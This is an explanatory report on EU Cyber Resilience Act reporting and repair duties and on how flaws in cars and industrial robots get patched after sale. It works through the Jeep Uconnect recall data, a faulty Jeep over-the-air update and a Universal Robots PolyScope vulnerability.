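The Act excludes vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles and their trailers. It also excludes medical devices, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own rules. It added protection against cyberattacks to the existing approval requirements for two- and three-wheeled vehicles.

A carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model. The UN rules on managing cybersecurity risks (Regulation 155) and protecting software updates (Regulation 156) are part of that approval.

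In the United States, the regulator NHTSA handled the Jeep's open connection through the recall system for safety defects. That system suits a flaw that lets a stranger cut a car's power on a highway. It is less clear how the system would apply to Volkswagen's leaked location records, which threatened owners' privacy but not their safety on the road.

### The duty to report attacks

Manufacturers covered by the European Union's Act must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An incident can be severe if it could have put malicious code into a product. A break-in at a server that sends updates to robots might therefore qualify even if the intruder didn't alter any robots.

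| Deadline | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Early warning, with the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available | Early warning, including whether the maker suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | General information about the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | Initial assessment, and what users can do |
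| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month of the 72-hour report |

The manufacturer normally files its report with the CSIRT of the EU country where it makes most of its product security decisions. ENISA usually receives the report at the same time. The CSIRT forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available and informs the market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and the CSIRT can do so if the manufacturer is slow.

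A CSIRT can delay forwarding a report, for example while the maker and a researcher are still coordinating disclosure. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) refers to a separate regulation, 2026/881, for the conditions. In rare cases ENISA also gets only an outline at first. These delays are sensible because they limit how many people know about an unrepaired flaw, and a collection of such reports would be valuable to attackers. But another country's CSIRT may then learn about the flaw too late to warn people there.

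The 24-hour period starts before the maker has fully investigated. Under the European Commission's guidance, as described in Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, a maker has to assess every warning sign immediately, including a message from a researcher. The period starts once that assessment shows with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product.

The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that this duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, while the duty to deal with its vulnerabilities ends. Authorities could therefore learn that criminals are attacking an old robot that nobody has a duty to repair.

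A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies don't face a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### The first months of reporting

ENISA opened the reporting platform on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. The first version was only in English and did not connect automatically to companies' systems, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies have to enter each report by hand. If the platform fails, Ireland's authority accepts urgent warnings by email, but the manufacturer must still file the official report once the platform is back (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

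The Act lets researchers and other members of the public report flaws voluntarily to a CSIRT or ENISA, but they can't yet do this through the platform. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, listed voluntary reports as a feature for a later phase. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* notes an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November.

ENISA doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028, when the Commission also has to assess how well the platform works. Until ENISA or the Commission publishes figures, outsiders can't tell whether few attacks on robots are known because few happen or because makers fail to notice them.

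### Repairs and security updates from December 2027

Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and will have to repair vulnerabilities "without delay". After releasing a security update, they must publish a description of the flaw and its severity. They can wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good.

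Makers will have to sell new products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, though they can agree on other settings with business customers for tailor-made equipment. Yarbo's shared root password and the default password on the Unitronics controllers would be difficult to defend under these rules.

Makers will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period should be longer for products expected to last longer. Each security update has to stay available for at least ten years, and buyers must be able to see when support will end. Where appropriate, updates should install automatically unless the owner opts out.

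The backlog of flaws found by AI could make it hard to meet the duty to repair without delay. In its 2026 assessment, as reported by Help Net Security, ENISA expects reports to arrive faster than many organisations can check them and fix the flaws.

It is also unclear how the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would apply to prompt injection, which no update removes entirely. A strict reading could keep AI assistants off the market. But the Act bases its requirements on the maker's own risk assessment, so a lenient reading might accept an assistant that resists most attacks.

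### A maker that dismisses a report

The rules now in force would probably not have changed the outcome where a maker dismissed a researcher's report. From December 2027, the rules could make a large difference for robots and industrial controllers, but not for cars.

Suppose the company that made Ines's mower replies, much as Yarbo first did, that the access is deliberate, and does nothing. It has to assess her message, but a flaw alone doesn't trigger a report, as Mondaq explains. Ines isn't a malicious actor, so her test doesn't count as active exploitation. The company doesn't have to report anything until it learns that somebody has attacked a customer's mower.

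If the company first sold the mower after 11 December 2027, ignoring a real flaw would break the law. Ines could report it to a CSIRT or a market surveillance authority. A market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to believe that the mower posed a significant risk would have to evaluate it. If the mower broke the rules, the authority would have to order the company to correct the problem, withdraw the mower from sale or recall it. If the company had no office in the EU, the authority could still put pressure on its importers, who aren't allowed to sell products they have reason to believe break the rules.

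This depends on the authority having the time and skill to examine a robot mower. It also wouldn't help most people who already own one, because earlier products are exempt from the repair duty unless somebody substantially modifies them. The company could fix only its new mowers.

Ines might therefore still have to publish. The Act requires makers to describe flaws they have fixed, and reported flaws enter the EU's public database only once a fix or workaround exists and the maker agrees. Owners would not learn from either about a flaw the company refuses to repair.

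The Act wouldn't have prevented Volkswagen's lawsuit either. The Act's call for governments to protect researchers isn't binding, and it wouldn't have covered Volkswagen's cars.

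## Patching machines already in use

The location of a flaw largely determines how a manufacturer can fix it, and so how long owners have to wait. Fiat Chrysler released a software fix for the Jeep's open connection on 16 July 2015, but at the end of September about 879,000 of the 1.4 million recalled vehicles still didn't have it. Subaru protected all its cars within a day of hearing about a flaw in its staff portal, because the flaw was on the company's own servers.

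### Five ways to close a flaw after sale

The delays below are rough judgements based on the cases so far, and they start when the fix is ready.

| Fix | Who has to act | Delay before most machines have it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the maker's servers | The maker | Hours | Flaws in the machine that an attacker can reach without the servers |
| Block in the mobile network | The carrier | Hours or days | The flaw itself, for anyone with another way in |
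| Over-the-air update | The maker, and often the owner | Days or weeks | Machines that are switched off, out of coverage or set to refuse updates |
| Dealer visit or USB stick | Every owner | Months | Machines whose owners ignore the notice |
| Replacement | Every owner, at some expense | Years | The old machine, for as long as somebody uses it |

Preparing a fix can take much longer than delivering it. SharkNinja took 20 weeks to correct the permissions on its vacuum cleaners, but the correction then applied to all of them at once.

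A network block such as Sprint's is useful because it can take effect before vehicles receive new software. But when Fiat Chrysler recalled some Jeep Renegades for the same flaw, NHTSA pointed out that the block might not cover every vehicle and that it left other routes of attack open.

Replacement is the last resort when a flaw is in the hardware or the maker no longer writes software for the product. Schneider, for example, advised moving to a newer safety controller after the attack on Petro Rabigh.

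A USB stick can deliver a patch to a machine that has no network connection, but criminals can send fake ones. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint notice with NHTSA, warned that someone could mail owners a stick containing malicious software or email them a link to a fake update. It told owners to check any recall notice with the manufacturer or the regulator before installing anything. A car that accepts only software with the manufacturer's digital signature would protect even owners who don't check.

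### The Chrysler recall, quarter by quarter

Fiat Chrysler first offered its fix through a service bulletin. It announced better security but also improvements for "customer convenience and enjoyment", so owners could easily have thought the update was optional. Eight days later the company turned the update into a recall, which it said would make more people aware of the software and get it installed faster.

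According to FCA's letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, they could download the software themselves, book a dealer visit of about half an hour, or wait for a USB stick in the post. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the results.

| Quarter | Report filed | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall | Added since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2015 | October 2015 | 537,305 | 37.9% | – |
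| October to December 2015 | January 2016 | 967,732 | 68.3% | 430,427 |
| January to March 2016 | April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 74.7% | 90,801 |
| April to June 2016 | July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80.1% | 76,226 |
| July to September 2016 | October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96.0% | 225,123 |
| October to December 2016 | January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98.2% | 31,263 |
| January to March 2017 | July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% | 6,467 |

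"Remedied" is slightly broader than "updated". It also covers vehicles that needed no repair when someone inspected them, and vehicles returned to inventory.

The company began sending letters on 25 August 2015, and most of the repairs came in the next four months. The pace then dropped sharply, presumably because the owners who would respond to a letter already had. Some owners also had updates fail, and FCA US had to revise its *Dealer Service Instructions for* (2015) in September to add steps for those cases.

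These counts also don't measure whether the software worked. NHTSA investigated that separately, as it told the company in September (NHTSA, 2015). An outside security evaluation found more vulnerabilities, which Sprint or further Uconnect updates then fixed. When NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016, it concluded that the remedies appeared to have removed the weaknesses that let a remote attacker affect the driving. Almost a third of the vehicles had not yet received the software by then.

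### How much unpatched time the recall left

One vehicle that goes one month without the fix adds one vehicle-month of exposure. The quarterly figures are enough for a rough total, with a few assumptions:

- No vehicle had the fix on 16 July 2015, when the company released it.
- Each count describes the last day of its quarter.
- Owners installed the fix at a steady rate between one count and the next.
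- Vehicles that somebody scrapped, stole or exported still count as unpatched. There were only a few thousand of these.

For each period, the exposure is the average number of unpatched vehicles multiplied by the number of months. The first period ran for two and a half months, and the number of unpatched vehicles fell from 1,416,376 to 879,071:

(1,416,376 + 879,071) ÷ 2 × 2.5 ≈ 2.9 million vehicle-months

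Adding the other six periods gives about 7.7 million vehicle-months by the end of March 2017, or five and a half months per vehicle. The weakest assumption is that repairs came at a steady rate within each period. The total would be 5.8 million if all the repairs in each period had come on its first day, and 9.7 million if they had all come on its last.

An over-the-air update that reached the whole fleet evenly over one month would have left about 0.7 million vehicle-months of exposure. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) didn't have that option in 2015. FCA's information sheet *Over-the-Air Software Update* (25 July 2017) says that "until now" customers had downloaded such software and installed it themselves. FCA US's *RA3 And RA4 Radio Over The Air Software Updates* covers the same types of radio the company had recalled two years earlier.

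But the total of 7.7 million vehicle-months overstates the risk. Sprint's block took effect about a week after the fix came out, when around 0.3 million had accumulated. After that, by the company's account, only the roughly 3% of owners with a Wi-Fi hotspot were still at risk, and only from somebody nearby. If those owners installed the fix at the same rate as everyone else, an attacker had a way in during about 220,000 of the remaining 7.4 million vehicle-months.

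Even that may be too high, since NHTSA's closing summary says the short-range weaknesses were blocked too, on 27 July. It may also be too low, because it leaves out attacks using a miniature cell tower, which Valasek and Miller thought would still work.

The estimate does not cover the worst period, before a fix was available. For nine months after the researchers' first report, every affected car on the road could be reached over the mobile network. A faster recall would not have protected cars during those months, but contacting Sprint earlier could have removed most of the danger.

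### The jump in the third quarter of 2016

By the summer of 2016, the recall had slowed to fewer than 80,000 vehicles a quarter. The company then reported 225,123 in three months. It did not explain the increase in its reports, and no public explanation is known.

In the recall of 7,810 Renegades, the number of vehicles remedied rose in the same quarter from 6,379 to 7,511, or from 81.7% to 96.2% (NHTSA, 2016). The main recall, which was 180 times larger, went from 80.1% to 96.0%. Two separate groups of owners are unlikely to have produced such similar increases by chance, so the company probably did something for both recalls at once.

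Another round of letters could explain what happened in the summer of 2016. The July edition of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) lists September 2015 as the date the company finished notifying owners, but the edition a year later lists June 2017. The company therefore seems to have written to some owners again, though perhaps too late to be the cause.

It could also have been a change in record-keeping. Owners who installed the software from a USB stick at home may not have told anyone, and the company might have found a way to identify their cars and add them all at once. In that case, many of the 225,123 vehicles had been safe for months, and the estimate of unpatched time is too high. This would explain why the two recalls ended up so close together, but there is no direct evidence for it.

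The information sheet of July 2017 makes over-the-air delivery an unlikely explanation. The count for another Chrysler recall, in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 16V-202* (2016), doubled in the same quarter, but its owners had only received their notices in June, so a rapid rise was normal.

### Why the regulator treated the flaw as a safety risk

A recall normally follows failures, such as brakes that have stopped working, but nobody had reported a crash or an injury from the Jeep flaw. According to its joint notice with the FBI, NHTSA still saw an unreasonable risk to safety because an attacker could get access to critical controls, the number of vehicles was huge, and an attack was likely once the researchers published most of their work, which they were about to do.

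The last of these is a little uncomfortable because it makes the risk depend partly on the researchers' plans. The vulnerability would have been just as easy to exploit if they had kept quiet, and a criminal who found it would not have announced a date. But NHTSA had to judge what would happen in the following weeks, and a published method makes an attack more likely.

The notice adds that the recall was still necessary after Sprint's block, to deal with the short-range weaknesses.

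Fiat Chrysler publicly denied that there was a defect, and in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), it said it had not determined that one existed. But the company told owners in a letter that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". This is probably standard wording rather than a change of mind, since the company used nearly the same sentence in a letter about another recall ten years later.

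In April 2016 NHTSA (2016) proposed general guidance for cases like this. If the cause of a software vulnerability is known, the agency argued, a defect exists whether or not anything has failed. To decide whether the defect is an unreasonable risk, it would consider five things:

- how long ago somebody discovered the vulnerability
- how much expertise an attacker needs
- how much the public knows about the system
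- how long an attacker has to carry out the attack
- how specialised the equipment is

Most of these factors would have counted against the Jeep. An outside firm had found the open connection 18 months before the fix, a detailed paper was forthcoming, and an attacker could reach a car whenever it was online, using an ordinary device on Sprint's network. Only the expertise required favoured the company, since controlling the car took far more skill than gaining access to its systems.

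The final guidance omitted the five factors. After several commenters asked for more work on cybersecurity, NHTSA (2016) postponed the subject and limited the September version to automated driving and similar technology. It said cybersecurity was still within its authority, and it kept the principle that a known software hazard can be a defect before anything fails. Neither version is binding, but a carmaker that waits for a crash before recalling a car with a known remote takeover flaw would also be taking a legal risk.

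### The Jeep update that cut the power

By October 2025, Fiat Chrysler's American company could send updates over the air, but one of them caused the kind of danger that such updates are meant to prevent. On Friday 10 October it sent Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids new software that, according to The Drive, was meant to patch the telematics system. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes how owners soon began to report error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, and how some needed a tow. One owner told The Drive that her car lost power before she could get out of her own neighbourhood.

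NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) attributes the problem to communication that could be incomplete after the update, between the telematics unit and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. The hybrid computer could then reset itself. If this happened on the road, the car lost drive power without warning. The recall covers 24,238 vehicles from model years 2023 to 2025.

The drivers of these cars experienced much the same thing as the journalist whose Jeep lost power on a highway in 2015, although nobody had broken into their cars. In both cases, the trouble began in a unit used mainly for communication. An update to the telematics unit can apparently stop a car even when the company doesn't intend to affect the engine.

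NHTSA called the company on 14 October, four days after the update went out, about more than 200 complaints it had received. Two days later, the company decided that there was a safety defect. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

By 17 October the company had stopped the power losses by changing "the backend policy", which seems to mean a setting on its own servers. This was quick, but the company treated it only as an interim measure. On 23 October, FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers to stop selling the affected vehicles and said that the final remedy was still in development. According to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), the interim letters that owners received in late November also offered no final remedy.

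A maker can limit this kind of damage by sending an update to a small group first. The complaints accumulated in less than four days, so a week-long trial on 500 Wranglers would probably have revealed the fault before the other 23,700 cars received the update. The company hasn't said publicly whether it ran one. If attackers are already using the flaw that an update closes, a trial leaves every car outside the group exposed for another week. For a flaw like the Jeep's in 2015, a network block could protect those cars during the trial.

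The failure is a poor argument against over-the-air updates in general. The same faulty software installed from a USB stick would also have cut the power, though in fewer cars at a time, and the company would have needed another stick or a dealer visit to undo it. But owners whose cars lost power after an update have a reason to put off the next one, even if it fixes a serious vulnerability.

### A critical flaw in factory robots

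Factories have stronger reasons to delay. Universal Robots, a Danish company, makes robot arms that work beside people. On 11 May 2026 it announced a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the arms. One of the software's network services didn't require a login, and it passed text to the arm's operating system without removing parts the system would treat as commands. Anyone who could reach that service could take over the arm's controller. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and urges every customer to install version 5.25.1, which fixes it.

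Operators had to take care even in finding out which version was safe, because published records disagreed. The description in NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* gives 5.21.1, while GCVE's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026), updated on the day of the company's announcement, gives 5.25.1. A factory running version 5.22 that relied on the wrong number, 5.21.1, would have concluded that it didn't need to update.

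A plant manager who delays patching because the robots are behind a firewall may leave them exposed. Universal Robots says that its arms aren't designed to be reachable from the internet and that a company's firewall normally prevents it. But Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often have no internal barriers, so an intruder who gets into any machine on the network may be able to reach the robots. She warns that this could endanger people near a single arm, or extend to a whole fleet and the equipment attached to it.

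A factory that can't update its robots immediately can put them behind a firewall, let only certain computers contact them, or switch off the vulnerable service. All of these are much quicker than a software update. But some customers use the network connection to control the arm remotely or coordinate it with other equipment, and may not be able to do without the service.

In May, CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) reported no known exploitation of the flaw, and the tracking service OffSeq still had no evidence of any on 30 October. This makes it easier to justify waiting to patch, although an intrusion through a factory's internal network might never become public. Nobody has published a count of how many arms run the fixed version. Chrysler had to file such figures every quarter because it had recalled its cars, but a software advisory creates no similar record.

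### Maintenance periods, recertification and the end of support

Suppose a bakery uses twelve robot arms to pack biscuits day and night, and stops the line for maintenance twice a year. If a patch comes out a week after one of these stops, the arms will run without it for nearly six months. The bakery could stop the line early, but it would lose production to prevent an attack that may never come. A failed update could also keep the line down for longer than planned. A sensible engineer would try the new version on one arm first, which also takes time.

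Then the bakery has to make sure the line is still safe. A robot that works beside people needs a safety assessment of the whole installation, including the gripper, the speed of the arm and the sensors that stop it when somebody comes close. New software could change how the arm behaves or how it communicates with those sensors, so someone may have to repeat the tests. In some industries, such as medicine manufacturing, the company may also have to document the change and get it approved. In its advisory, CISA reminds companies to analyse the impact of defensive measures before applying them.

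Universal Robots offers the repair to one network service as part of a complete new version of PolyScope. The repair itself shouldn't affect how an arm moves, but a factory that has skipped several versions would also receive all their other changes. The longer a factory puts off updating, the more it has to test when it does. A maker could reduce this testing by also issuing the security fix on its own for older versions, though it would then have to maintain and test several versions at once.

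A robot arm or an industrial controller can be mechanically sound long after its maker has stopped supporting the software, and any flaw found after that date will stay unpatched. The owner can either pay for a replacement and another safety assessment, or keep the machine and isolate it from the network.

Isolation can work for years on a machine that doesn't need to communicate. It fails when a contractor plugs in a modem to avoid a trip, or when someone connects the robot to a new production system that uses its data. Attackers entered a Polish heat plant through a private mobile network that was also meant to isolate equipment from outsiders. A factory that relies on isolation therefore has to keep checking what its old machines are connected to for as long as it runs them.
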